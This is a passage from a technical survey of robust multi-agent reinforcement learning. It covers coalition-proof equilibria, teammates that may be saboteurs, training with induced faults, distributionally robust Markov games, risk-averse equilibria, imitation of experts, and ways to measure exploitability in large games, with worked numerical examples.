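In the prisoner's dilemma with 0.6 each for mutual cooperation and 0.2 each for mutual defection, let a player who defects alone get 1 and the other get 0. The solution is to toss a coin to decide who defects while the other cooperates:

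| Joint behaviour | Gain for one player who always defects | Average gain if both always cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.4 | 0 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0.4 |
| A coin toss decides who defects | 0.1 | 0.1 |

No distribution does better, because the two gains, averaged over the players, always add up to at least 0.2. But as with coarse correlated equilibria, this considers only deviations that players commit to before the coin toss. A player told to cooperate would still gain 0.2 by defecting. In the coin game, fair coins are already optimal, but a pair can still gain 0.5 each. A coalition's small incentive to deviate also doesn't limit the damage it could do to others.

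Liu and colleagues prove that computing the solution for many players is NP-hard, even if only single players can deviate. A coarse correlated equilibrium is easier to compute because it only requires that nobody gains by deviating, whereas this solution must make the gain as small as possible, which may mean making it negative. Their algorithm avoids the difficulty when each player's payoff depends on only a few others. Suppose 30 players with three actions each stand in a row, and each affects only itself and its neighbours. There are about $2 \times 10^{14}$ joint actions, but the algorithm can work with groups of three adjacent players, each with 27 joint actions, while keeping overlapping groups consistent.

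If the measure is instead the smallest gain of any member, which is closer to resilience, the problem is NP-hard even when the whole payoff table is small.

### Teammates of unknown type

In a cooperative team, all agents share a reward, so the danger is a faulty or hijacked teammate rather than collusion. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives each agent a hidden type, cooperative or hostile, that lasts for the whole episode. At most one agent is hostile, and it does as much damage as it can to teammates whose strategies are fixed.

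Earlier methods maximized the average result over the possible types, using only their prior probabilities. Li and colleagues have the agents update their beliefs from what they observe. If $H$ is what an agent has seen so far, $\theta$ the types and $V_\theta$ the team's expected return, the agent chooses its strategy to achieve

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid H)} \left[ \min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta(\pi, \hat\pi) \right]$$

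where $\hat\pi$ is the hostile agent's strategy.

For example, suppose a robot earns an average of 10 a round by carrying loads with a healthy partner, loses 20 with a saboteur and earns 2 by working alone. If 10% of partners are saboteurs, working together earns 7 on average, so a robot that never updates its beliefs always works together, even with a saboteur. Now suppose that saboteurs always drop the load and healthy partners drop it 10% of the time. After one drop, the probability that the partner is a saboteur rises to 53%. Working alone is better when this probability is above 27%, so a robot that updates its beliefs stops cooperating.

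Li and colleagues prove that their kind of equilibrium exists in finite games, though it may require randomized strategies, and that in the long run it does at least as well as one based on prior probabilities. The proof assumes that beliefs converge to the true types. They can do so only if a saboteur behaves differently from a healthy teammate, and a saboteur that acts healthy until a critical moment gives no warning.

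In the experiments, a neural network estimated the beliefs. One task was a StarCraft battle of four units against three, with one of the four under hostile control. Teams trained by other methods were easy to mislead. In one case, the hostile unit advanced and two damaged teammates retreated as if help were coming, leaving the third teammate to be destroyed. Averaged over several kinds of attack, reward under the new method was 25% higher than under the baselines in StarCraft, and about 6% higher in a foraging task and a small matrix game.

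### Training with breakdowns

Training against an adversary that interferes at every step can make a team so cautious that it does badly when nothing is wrong. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2026) limits the interference with a method called MARTA, which adds two learners during training. A "Switcher" decides at each step whether an agent malfunctions and which one, and an "Adversary" controls that agent's action, either at random or to do the most harm. The Switcher receives a fixed penalty for each malfunction, so it learns to cause one only where the team's expected loss is larger than the penalty. Another version limits the Switcher to a fixed number of malfunctions. In a traffic task, the Switcher concentrated malfunctions at intersections and where cars enter or leave.

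The game between the team and the Switcher has a unique minimax value, and a form of Q-learning converges to it. The proofs cover values stored in tables or approximated linearly, but not the neural networks used in the experiments. When agents malfunctioned during the tests, MARTA raised the final return of QMIX, a standard algorithm, by 11% in the traffic task, 21% in a pursuit task and 45% in foraging. In StarCraft it raised the return by 115% with three units but only 9% with eight, probably because losing one unit matters less in a larger team. Each result is an average of only three training runs.

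Mguni and colleagues also compared MARTA with Li and colleagues' method. The two did about equally well when the faulty agent was always the same. MARTA did better when any agent could malfunction at any step, but that setting violates the other method's assumption that types stay fixed for an episode. MARTA targets mechanical faults such as stuck motors, so these results don't show how well it would protect against a saboteur that plans ahead.

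### Saboteurs who hold back

Both methods rely on training against attacks that the team's developer controls. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, ask what a team can learn from real attackers whose actions it can't see. A central controller announces a joint action. An unknown but fixed group of compromised agents sees the announced action and may secretly replace its own part. The controller observes only the announced action, the reward and the next state.

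Let $v^*$ be the highest return that the team can guarantee against these agents, $W(\pi_k)$ the return that its strategy in episode $k$ guarantees, and $m_k$ its expected return given what the attackers actually do. The team's "security regret" over $K$ episodes is then the sum of two parts:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ v^* - W(\pi_k) \right] = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ v^* - m_k \right] + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ m_k - W(\pi_k) \right]$$

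The team can learn to keep the first part small. The second part, the response gap, measures how much worse the attackers could have made things, and the team can't observe it.

Sun and Wang prove that no algorithm can guarantee low security regret against attackers who may hold back. Their argument can be illustrated with a team that chooses between two routes each day. One route always earns 1. The other earns 1 if the compromised agent does nothing and 0 if it interferes. If the agent never interferes, both routes earn 1 every day, and the team cannot tell which is safe. Whatever learning rule the team uses, there is a version of the game in which it takes the unsafe route at least half the time on average. Its security regret then grows by at least 0.5 a day, even though it earns the maximum every day.

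If the attackers always do their worst, the response gap is zero and the team can learn. Sun and Wang's algorithm has a security regret of about

$$H^2 S \sqrt{AK}$$

plus the expected response gap, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the number of joint actions. With ten steps, ten states and nine joint actions, an average of 0.1 per episode takes about 900 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The constant in the proved bound is 114, which multiplies this number by about 13,000. The algorithm also relies on a routine for choosing strategies that nobody has shown how to run efficiently. It never needs to identify the compromised agents.

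Whether the team should randomize also depends on whether the attackers see its plan before acting. If they do, the team gains nothing by randomizing, but if they don't, randomizing may be essential, as in matching pennies.

### Adversaries that must be rational

Training an agent against a partner that minimizes its reward can make it robust in zero-sum games, but in a cooperative game the partner can refuse to cooperate. Suppose an agent chooses between two tools, and its partner can bring a part for either tool or break the machine. Each gets a reward of 1 if the part fits the chosen tool, 0 if it doesn't, and −1 if the machine is broken. An adversarial partner always breaks the machine, so the agent gets −1 whichever tool it chooses and learns nothing.

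Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, require the adversary's strategy to be a best response to at least one strategy that a partner could have:

$$\max_{\pi_i} O_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \quad \text{such that } \pi_i \in BR_i(\pi'_{-i}) \text{ for some } \pi'_{-i}$$

where $O_i$ is the adversary's objective, such as making the other agent's reward low. Breaking the machine is never a best response. The adversary can only bring the part for the tool that the agent uses less often, which would be sensible with a partner who preferred that tool. The agent learns to use each tool half of the time, which earns it 0.5 on average with any partner who doesn't break the machine. In a two-player zero-sum game the restriction changes nothing, because the most harmful strategy is already a best response to the agent's own.

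Rational Policy Gradient enforces the restriction indirectly. The adversary trains mainly to earn as much reward as it can when playing with another learner, the "manipulator". The manipulator adjusts its own behaviour so that the adversary learns to play in ways that work badly with the agent under test. To do this, it calculates how its behaviour will change the adversary's next learning step, much like the patient opponents who steer a no-regret learner. Developers discard the manipulator after training.

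Lauffer and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together. An agent trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with a rational adversary. The agent had learned to pass its partner clockwise, but the adversary moved counterclockwise, so they blocked each other.

In a second game, two players collect coins and earn 1 if they present the same colour. Lauffer and colleagues trained agents in several ways and then attacked them, with these average rewards:

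| How the agent was trained | Unrestricted adversary | Rational adversary | Rational adversary that maximizes regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against an unrestricted adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Against a rational adversary | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against a rational adversary that maximizes regret | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The adversary in the last column looks for behaviour that makes the agent under attack do badly but lets another agent do well. It found a serious weakness in the self-play agent that the ordinary rational adversary had missed, so one failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. Training against either kind of rational adversary removed most of this weakness. Training against an unrestricted adversary produced an agent that earned nothing with any partner. No agent earned anything once its partner refused to collect coins.

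The method therefore prepares agents for competent partners with unfamiliar habits, but does little to protect them against saboteurs. The definition of "rational" may also be too broad. In one Overcooked kitchen, neither cook can finish a dish alone. If one does nothing, the team scores zero whatever the other does, so every strategy, including blocking the way, is a best response to that partner. The training procedure may be what prevents sabotage in such games, since the adversary also spends a small part of its time earning rewards with the agent it will be tested on. Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that this procedure always leads to rational strategies.

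## What if the agent has the wrong model of the game?

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the agent knows the game, or learns it in the place where it will play. But developers often train agents in a simulator, which may be inaccurate about how slippery a road is or how often a motor stalls. An agent may also be wrong about the other players' goals, or know the game only from recordings of experts. It can then play its part of an equilibrium of the wrong game perfectly and still do badly in the real one.

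### Planning for a range of models

A distributionally robust Markov game replaces the single model with a set of models. Each player starts from an estimate $P$ of the transition probabilities, which say how likely each next state is after each joint action. It then assumes that at every step the true probabilities lie within a chosen distance $\rho_i$ of the estimate. The usual measure is total variation, the amount of probability that has to move between next states to turn one distribution into the other:

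$$\mathrm{TV}(P', P) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{s'} |P'(s') - P(s')|$$

If $\mathcal{U}_i$ is player $i$'s set of models, its robust value is what a joint strategy earns it under the worst of them:

$$V_i^{\text{rob}}(\pi) = \min_{P' \in \,\mathcal{U}_i} V_i^{\pi, P'}$$

In a robust Nash equilibrium, the players choose independently and no player can raise their robust value by deviating alone. The definitions of robust correlated and coarse correlated equilibria also replace the ordinary value with the robust value.

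Suppose two couriers each choose between a bridge and a road. A courier earns 10 for crossing the bridge safely, 0 if it gives way, and 7 for taking the road. In the simulator, the bridge holds 95% of the time under one courier and 80% of the time under both. Each courier allows for a distance of 0.2, so the true chance that the bridge holds may be up to 20 percentage points lower:

| Courier's route | Chance of arriving in the simulator | Average payoff in the simulator | Worst-case payoff |
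|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, alone | 95% | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| Bridge, shared | 80% | 8 | 6 |
| Road | 100% | 7 | 7 |

If the couriers trust the simulator, both take the bridge, because it is better whatever the other does. In the worst case, a shared bridge earns fewer points on average than the road, so there are two robust equilibria without randomization. In each, one courier takes the bridge and the other takes the road. Compared with sharing the bridge, the courier on the road averages 1 point less if the simulator is right, but 1 point more if a shared bridge holds only 60% of the time.

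When each player in a two-player zero-sum game plans for the model that is worst for itself, the values they expect no longer add up to zero. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) cites a proof that finding a robust Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even in such games if the rewards are uncertain. An agent that needs only a security value can instead treat the opponent and the choice of model as one adversary.

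### Learning a robust equilibrium

Agents that learn by interacting collect data from the training environment, but the worst case may involve events that never happen there. Suppose the couriers' models also allow up to a 20% chance that the road floods, but it never floods in training. If a flood reduces a courier's payoff to 0, the road's worst case is 5.6 and sharing the bridge becomes the better choice, whereas if a flood is harmless, the road's worst case is still 7. The couriers can't learn which is true however long they train, because they never see a flood.

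*Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proves that in some games this makes learning impossible. It defines regret as the largest gain in robust value that any player could get by changing only its own strategy, summed over the episodes. With any algorithm, this regret can grow in proportion to the number of episodes.

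Their remedy is to assume that the game has failure states, which pay nothing and which the players never leave, such as a crash. The worst case is then always to move probability towards failure, and the learner knows in advance what failure is worth. With $H$ steps per episode, $S$ states, $A$ joint actions and a smallest distance of $\rho$, the regret of their algorithm over $K$ episodes is about

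$$\sqrt{\min\{1/\rho,\, H\}\, H^2 S A K}$$

The factor $1/\rho$ reflects how early the game can end in the worst case. If 20% of the probability can move to failure at every step, the worst-case game lasts only about five steps on average, however long the full game is.

Another measure of distance, Kullback–Leibler divergence, excludes any event that cannot happen in training, so it needs no failure states. But the regret bound then contains a much larger factor. For ten steps, the number of samples includes a factor of $e^{200}$, or about $10^{87}$, although Farhat and colleagues note that a factor based on the rarest transition can replace it.

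The number of joint actions $A$ is also a problem because it grows exponentially with the number of players. In ordinary Markov games, a learner can avoid this growth by treating the other players as part of its environment and averaging over what they do. Wang gives an example of why this fails when the model may be wrong. Suppose the next state is worth 0 or 1, and up to half of the probability may shift from one state to the other. One of the opponent's actions leads to the first state, for a worst case of 0, and the other leads to the second, for a worst case of 0.5. If the opponent plays each action half the time, the average worst case is 0.25. A learner that averaged over the opponent's actions first would treat both states as equally likely and calculate a worst case of 0, because shifting half of the probability could make the first state certain.

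Wang's algorithm therefore asks a simulator for a whole batch of next states after the same joint action, and every player calculates its worst case from that batch. The algorithm finds an approximate robust coarse correlated equilibrium, and the number of samples depends on how many actions each player has, not on the number of joint actions. These are the bounds for ten steps, ten states, three actions per player, a distance of 0.2 and an error of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms:

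| Players | Samples by interaction (Farhat and colleagues) | Samples from a simulator (Wang) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 million | 19 trillion |
| 10 | 300 billion | 19 trillion |
| 20 | 17,000 trillion | 19 trillion |

Wang's bound is smaller for games with 14 or more players, but it requires a simulator that can start from any state. Farhat and colleagues argue that learning by interaction may always depend on the number of joint actions. However, they proved their lower bound for Nash equilibria, where Wang expects exponential growth even without uncertainty about the model.

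Tables of values are impractical in games with very many states. *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (Zheng and Lin, 2025) instead describes each state and joint action by $d$ features and assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in them. Under a further condition on the features, the regret for coarse correlated equilibria is about $dH\min\{1/\rho, H\}\sqrt{K}$. With 20 features and the same ten steps and distance, reaching an average regret of 0.1 takes about 100 million episodes. This result too requires the worst state to have a value of zero.

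*Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2026) covers more general ways to represent values, including neural networks. Its regret bound also grows like $\sqrt{K}$, but depends on the complexity of the representation rather than directly on the number of states or joint actions. This difference doesn't help agents that use a table with an entry for every joint action, because such a table is itself complex. In tests with altered transition probabilities, the paper's method was much more robust than a version that ignored model error.

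*Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (Roch and Wang, 2025) proves that robust Nash equilibria exist for tasks that never end and are judged by long-run average reward, provided the game meets certain conditions about which states the players can reach from one another.

### A stricter equilibrium

In a robust equilibrium, a player compares the worst case of its own strategy with the worst case of a deviation, and these worst cases may occur under different models. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which no player can gain by deviating under any model in the set.

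The courier game has no equilibrium of this kind. When both couriers take the bridge, one would gain by leaving if a shared bridge holds only 60% of the time. When they split up, the courier on the road would gain by joining the other if a shared bridge holds 80% of the time. When both take the road, either would gain by switching to the bridge. Randomizing doesn't help, because a courier will randomize only if it is indifferent between the routes, and it can't be indifferent under every model.

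An algorithm by He and Parker narrows the set of models as data comes in. It eventually returns either an approximate equilibrium of the true game or a proof that the game has no exact equilibrium in which behaviour depends only on the current state. It works for two players if a central learner controls both during training and knows which transitions are possible. The number of episodes it needs also depends on the chance of reaching the least accessible relevant combination of state and joint action. If that chance is 1% per episode, the bound for a game with ten steps, ten states and three actions per player is about 90 billion episodes for an error of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

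### What lies outside the guarantee

A robust value holds only if the true model is in the set. If the bridge holds only half the time under a single courier, that courier averages 5 instead of the 7.5 it counted on. Widening the set reduces performance. A player that earns 1 point per step for ten steps in training has a robust value of only about 4.5 if the set allows 20% of the probability to move to failure after each step.

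The sets can also be unrealistically pessimistic. They allow the worst error at every state, step and joint action separately, even if such errors would never occur together. Researchers accept this because finding the best strategy for sets that don't treat errors separately can be NP-hard, even with a single agent.

The guarantee doesn't cover hostile players either, because a robust value is calculated with the other players' strategies held fixed. In the courier game, if the courier on the road switches to the bridge, the other courier's worst case falls from 7.5 to 6. A courier who trusts the simulator would make that switch, expecting 8 instead of 7. As with ordinary Nash equilibria, players may also gain by deviating together. No choice of $\rho_i$ prevents this, because the set contains errors about the environment, not about the players.

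### Why equilibria jump

Even a small error in a model can completely change which equilibrium is selected. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two players earn 1 each if both choose their first action, $\alpha$ each if both choose their second, and 0 otherwise. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria for any positive $\alpha$. The standard rules for choosing between them select the first if $\alpha$ is below 1 and the second if it is above 1. So if the estimate of $\alpha$ changes from 0.99 to 1.01, the probability of the first action drops from 100% to 0.

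Many learning algorithms for Markov games solve a small game like this at every state in every episode, using estimated values. Tiny changes in the estimates can make the agents switch between equilibria from one episode to the next. Zheng and Lin point out that coarse correlated equilibria have the same problem.

### Players who make mistakes and avoid risk

Equilibria change more smoothly if players sometimes make mistakes, especially cheap ones. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player chooses better actions more often but never rules any out. In the version that Gonzales and colleagues use as an example, the probabilities are

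$$\pi_i(a_i) = \frac{e^{\lambda u_i(a_i, \pi_{-i})}}{\sum_{a_i'} e^{\lambda u_i(a_i', \pi_{-i})}}$$

where $\lambda$ measures the player's precision. At $\lambda = 0$ play is uniformly random, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches a Nash equilibrium.

At $\lambda = 1$, changing $\alpha$ from 0.99 to 1.01 lowers the probability of the first action only from 50.25% to 49.75%. But the players match only about half the time, so their average payoff is about 0.5 instead of 1. At $\lambda = 5$, they can match more than 98% of the time, but the game again has one equilibrium near each matching outcome, and the players again have to choose between them.

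*Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, 2024) adds risk aversion. Each player imagines that the others may depart from their expected strategies $\pi_{-i}$ in the way that hurts it most, with larger departures carrying a larger penalty. With a standard penalty, a strategy's risk-adjusted payoff is

$$\min_{q} \left[ u_i(\pi_i, q) + \frac{1}{\tau}\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{-i}) \right] = -\frac{1}{\tau} \ln \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i} \sim \pi_{-i}}\left[ e^{-\tau u_i(\pi_i, a_{-i})} \right]$$

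where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and a larger $\tau$ means more risk aversion.

In a stag hunt, for example, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt the stag. A hunter who goes for a hare always gets 2, and one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. If the partner hunts the stag 90% of the time, hunting the stag yields 3.6 on average. Its risk-adjusted payoff is 2.15 at $\tau = 1$ but only 1.15 at $\tau = 2$, so the more cautious hunter, with $\tau = 2$, prefers the hare's certain 2.

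In a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium, each player maximizes its risk-adjusted payoff, with some randomness in its choices. If players are sufficiently risk-averse and imprecise, no-regret learning finds such an equilibrium efficiently. The method gives every player an imaginary adversary who chooses $q$, and computes a coarse correlated equilibrium of the enlarged game. Gonzales and colleagues prove that the equilibrium strategies then change by at most a constant times the error in the payoffs. They also show that the equilibria of Lanzetti and colleagues, in which players prepare for behaviour within a fixed distance of what they expect, are a special case.

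*Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2025) proves that a form of Q-learning converges to such an equilibrium in two-player games with discounted rewards. The proof requires a discount factor below a limit that depends on the players' risk aversion and precision, so it may not cover games in which the distant future matters a lot.

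### Tests with unfamiliar partners

Gonzales and colleagues tested agents of this kind in a stag hunt on a 9 × 9 grid. When paired with their training partners, the less risk-averse agents learned to hunt stags and scored nearly 60 as a team, while the most risk-averse hunted hares and scored about 20. The researchers then made the partner repeat one fixed action in a random share of its moves. The hare hunters kept most of their score, and the stag hunters lost much of theirs. But these results are percentages of each team's original score, and a stag-hunting team has to lose two-thirds of its score before it does worse than the hare hunters originally did.

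The results in the cooking game Overcooked are stronger evidence, because moderate risk aversion lowered scores only slightly when agents cooked with their usual partners. When the partner repeated a fixed action 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their score. Agents trained with Nash equilibria, with quantal responses alone, or with little risk aversion kept less than 40%.

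Gonzales and colleagues also paired agents that had trained with different algorithms and had never played together. The risk-averse agents nearly always earned at least as much as their partners, and moderately risk-averse ones earned two to three times as much as partners trained with Nash equilibria. Since both cooks share the reward for each delivered soup, the gap presumably comes from the extra rewards for steps such as filling the pot. It may therefore reflect which cook did more of the work rather than how well the team did. None of the partners had trained to make the other agent fail.

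### Learning from recordings

If nobody can write down the rewards, developers can train agents to copy experts' recorded play. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains each agent to choose the action its expert chose in each recorded state. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) ask in *Matching Multiple Experts* what this guarantees when the experts play a Nash equilibrium.

Let $\epsilon$ be the average difference between an expert's probabilities and its clone's, added up over actions and measured in the states that the experts visit, for the player with the largest difference. With $n$ players and discount factor $\gamma$, no player's clone earns less than its expert did by more than

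$$\frac{n\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

as long as the clones play one another. For two players, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, this is 0.2 on a scale from −10 to 10.

There is no such bound on exploitability, which Bergerault and colleagues measure as the most any player could gain by deviating alone. Suppose two experts earn 0 every step. One could open with a strange move but never does, because the other would punish it. The recordings therefore don't show the punishment, and even a clone that matches the recorded play perfectly may respond wrongly to the move. If that mistake lets the opponent earn 1 in each of the nine later steps, the opponent gains 9 by opening with the strange move. More recordings of the same experts wouldn't help, because they never make that move against each other.

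If experts in a Nash equilibrium visit every state and the clones match their actions exactly, the clones are in a Nash equilibrium too. Matching only how often the experts visit each state isn't enough, because different actions with different rewards can lead to the same states.

If each expert's strategy is the best one whatever the others do, the exploitability of imperfect clones is at most twice the bound on lost value, or 0.4 in the example. For other games, Bergerault and colleagues add a term for how much a player's best response can change when the others' strategies change slightly. If the best response can change completely, the bound for $\gamma = 0.9$ is at least 200, ten times the largest possible loss. They suggest that randomness and risk aversion could reduce this term, since both make best responses change more gradually.

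### Wrong beliefs about other players' goals

An agent may understand the environment but misjudge what the other players want. *Learning to Play General-Sum Games against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents* (Zhao, Trott and colleagues, 2023) studies a leader, such as a government setting taxes, who commits to a policy that followers respond to. If the leader's estimates of the followers' payoffs are slightly off, or the followers make small mistakes, the followers' behaviour is still an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium of the game as the leader sees it. Zhao and colleagues therefore train the leader against the approximate equilibrium that is worst for the leader. In a simulated economy, this produced a tax policy that raised welfare by up to 15%, even with kinds of taxpayers that were absent from training.

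This protects the leader against small errors, but an opponent can also mislead an agent deliberately. In *Inception*, McMahan, Chen and colleagues (2024) study players who spread false information about their own payoffs. For example, a bidder may misstate what it intends to bid so that others bid less. The victim reasons correctly about the game it believes it is in, but prepares for an action the opponent does not intend to take. McMahan and colleagues show that harmful false payoffs can be easy to compute, because a victim that assumes its opponent is rational responds predictably to them. Better equilibrium computation wouldn't help the victim, since its error is in the payoffs it starts from.

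A player can ignore all claims about the opponent's payoffs and play its security strategy, though in a general-sum game this may earn it far less than trusting an honest opponent would. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player that knows its own payoffs also knows the opponent's, so it does not need such claims.

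## How is exploitability measured in large games?

A computer can calculate an agent's exploitability exactly if it can work through every position the agent might face. Most poker-like games and video games are too large for this, so researchers train an opponent against the agent and see how much the opponent wins, or let several agents play one another and compare win rates. Neither method can prove that an agent is hard to exploit. In five fairly large games where exploitability can be measured exactly, common learning methods did at least as well as methods built on convergence theorems.

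### Finding an exact best response

A trained agent usually has to play both sides of a game. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be its strategies for the two seats. Rudolph and colleagues define its exploitability as

$$\text{expl}(\pi) = \frac{\max_{\pi_1'} u_1(\pi_1', \pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'} u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2')}{2}$$

Exploitability is the average amount an opponent wins by playing a best response, taking each seat in half of the games. The value of the game cancels out, so it isn't needed for the calculation. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, exploitability lies between 0 and 1. At 0.2, a best-responding opponent wins 60% of games if there are no draws, and at 1 it wins every game.

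Hidden information complicates the calculation. Suppose an agent in a card game is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand. It always bets 1 chip with a strong hand and does so 80% of the time with a weak one. The pot already contains 1 chip, so an opponent who calls gains 2 chips against a weak hand and loses 1 against a strong one. The opponent would like to call only against weak hands, but it can't see the agent's cards, so it has to respond to both hands the same way. The agent's hand is weak in four out of nine bets, so calling earns 1/3 of a chip on average, and folding earns nothing.

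In general, the computer starts at the end of the game and works backwards. An information state is everything a player knows when it has to act. At each information state $s$, the best response is the action $a$ with the highest

$$\sum_{h \in s} p(h)\, u(h, a)$$

The sum covers every hidden position $h$ that fits what the opponent knows. The term $p(h)$ is the probability that chance and the agent's strategy lead to $h$ if the opponent plays towards it, and $u(h,a)$ is what action $a$ earns the opponent there, given the later choices that the computer has already worked out. A best-responding opponent will head for whichever branch the agent plays worst, so the calculation needs the agent's probabilities in every branch, including those that its usual opponents never enter.

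### What a trained opponent shows

When a full calculation is impossible, researchers freeze the agent and train an opponent, or exploiter, to beat it. A best response wins at least as much as any other opponent, so the exploiter's winnings beyond the value of the game are a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. If the exploiter wins a lot, the agent is exploitable, but if it wins little, the agent may be robust or the search may have been too short or badly tuned.

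An agent could play perfectly except that it gives up when its opponent opens with one particular sequence of 20 moves, each chosen from two options. Anyone who knows the sequence can win every game, but an exploiter that explores at random will try it only about once in a million games. A weakness is easier to find when partial progress toward exploiting it also earns some reward.

### Why win rates mislead

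Win rates between agents are easier to measure than exploitability, and researchers often summarize them as Elo ratings, which give each player one number. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. If A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, all three end up with about the same rating, which wrongly predicts that their games will be even.

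Tournament rankings also depend on who takes part. Suppose six agents always play rock, three always play scissors and one always plays paper. The paper agent comes first, with an average of 0.33 points a game against the others. If three more scissors agents join, its average falls to 0, and the rock agents come first with 0.42. A player that chose each move with equal probability would be the only one nobody could exploit, but it would average 0 in both tournaments and win neither.

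*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) studies agents that continue to train during a game, starting from the current situation. One method assumes that the opponent has followed a known strategy so far. In rock-paper-scissors, if that strategy plays paper slightly too often, the agent may drift towards always playing scissors, which would make it easy to exploit. Another method lets an imaginary opponent reconsider its earlier moves, which ensures that the agent doesn't become more exploitable, provided that training converges.

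In large versions of Battleship and the card game Goofspiel, Kubicek and colleagues couldn't calculate exploitability, so they compared the methods by match results, mainly against the original agent. The method without the guarantee often won more, even though they had limited how far it could drift. Its higher win rate doesn't show whether it had also become more exploitable.

### Four training methods with proofs

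Fictitious play repeatedly computes a best response to the average of the opponent's past strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with rock, they switch to paper until the average contains about twice as much paper as rock, then switch to scissors, and so on. In a two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of the average strategy goes to zero. The deep-learning version, neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), trains one network to approximate the best response and a second to imitate the first network's average past behaviour.

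Double oracle keeps a list of strategies for each player. In each round, it fills in a payoff table for the listed strategies, finds an equilibrium, and expands each player's list with a best response to the opponent's equilibrium mix. In rock-paper-scissors, if both lists start with only rock, the method adds paper, then scissors, and then finds the uniform equilibrium. The process stops when no best response improves on the current mix, but in large games this can take a very long time. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the deep-learning version, trains a network for each best response and estimates the payoff table from sample games.

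Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) runs a separate no-regret learner at every information state. A simple learner plays each action in proportion to its accumulated regret and never plays actions with negative regret, so regrets of 3, 1 and −2 give probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0. CFR weights the payoffs at each information state by the probability that the player would reach it if they tried, which depends only on chance and the opponent's strategy. With these weights, low regret at every information state implies low regret in the whole game, so the average strategies approach equilibrium.

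Magnetic mirror descent (MMD) improves the current strategy $\pi_t$ while pulling it towards a fixed "magnet" $\rho$, such as uniform play. If $q(a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$, the next strategy is

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi} \left[ \sum_a \pi(a)\, q(a) \;-\; \alpha\, D(\pi, \rho) \;-\; \frac{D(\pi, \pi_t)}{\eta} \right]$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term rewards good actions, the second penalizes distance from the magnet, and the third limits the size of the step. Solving for the probabilities gives

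$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \propto \left[ \pi_t(a)\, \rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\, e^{\eta q(a)} \right]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}$$

When $\alpha = 0$, this is multiplicative weights, whose strategies can cycle around an equilibrium forever. A positive $\alpha$ makes the exponent less than 1, so old payoffs count for less every round. This damps the cycles, and the strategies being played can converge without averaging.

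The pull towards the magnet also keeps the strategies away from an exact Nash equilibrium. Holeček and Lisý (2026) note in *NashDreamer* that MMD with a fixed magnet is guaranteed to reach only a quantal response equilibrium, in which players still make some mistakes. Developers can get closer to a Nash equilibrium by reducing $\alpha$ during training or moving the magnet. A related method, regularized Nash dynamics (R-NaD), builds the pull into the rewards and periodically resets its reference strategy to the current one.

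### What neural networks change

The proofs for fictitious play and double oracle assume exact best responses. A trained network may fail to find the reply that would beat the current mix of strategies, just as an exploiter may fail to find an agent's weakness. PSRO can then appear to have finished while its strategy is still highly exploitable. NFSP also has to imitate the average strategy, and may do so inaccurately.

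CFR has a different problem when it learns from sample games. The most direct deep version divides each result by the probability of the sampled path, to correct for the paths it didn't sample. If a path has ten moves with a probability of 1/3 each, its result is multiplied by 59,049. A network learns poorly from such erratic numbers. A newer version called ESCHER avoids the division, but it has to explore with a fixed, uniform strategy, which rarely visits the situations that matter.

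The proofs also treat the strategy as a table, in which changing one entry doesn't affect the others. In a network, all situations share the same parameters. Kubicek and colleagues found that keeping what the network had learned in one part of the game made its play worse in other parts, so they reset the network after every game.

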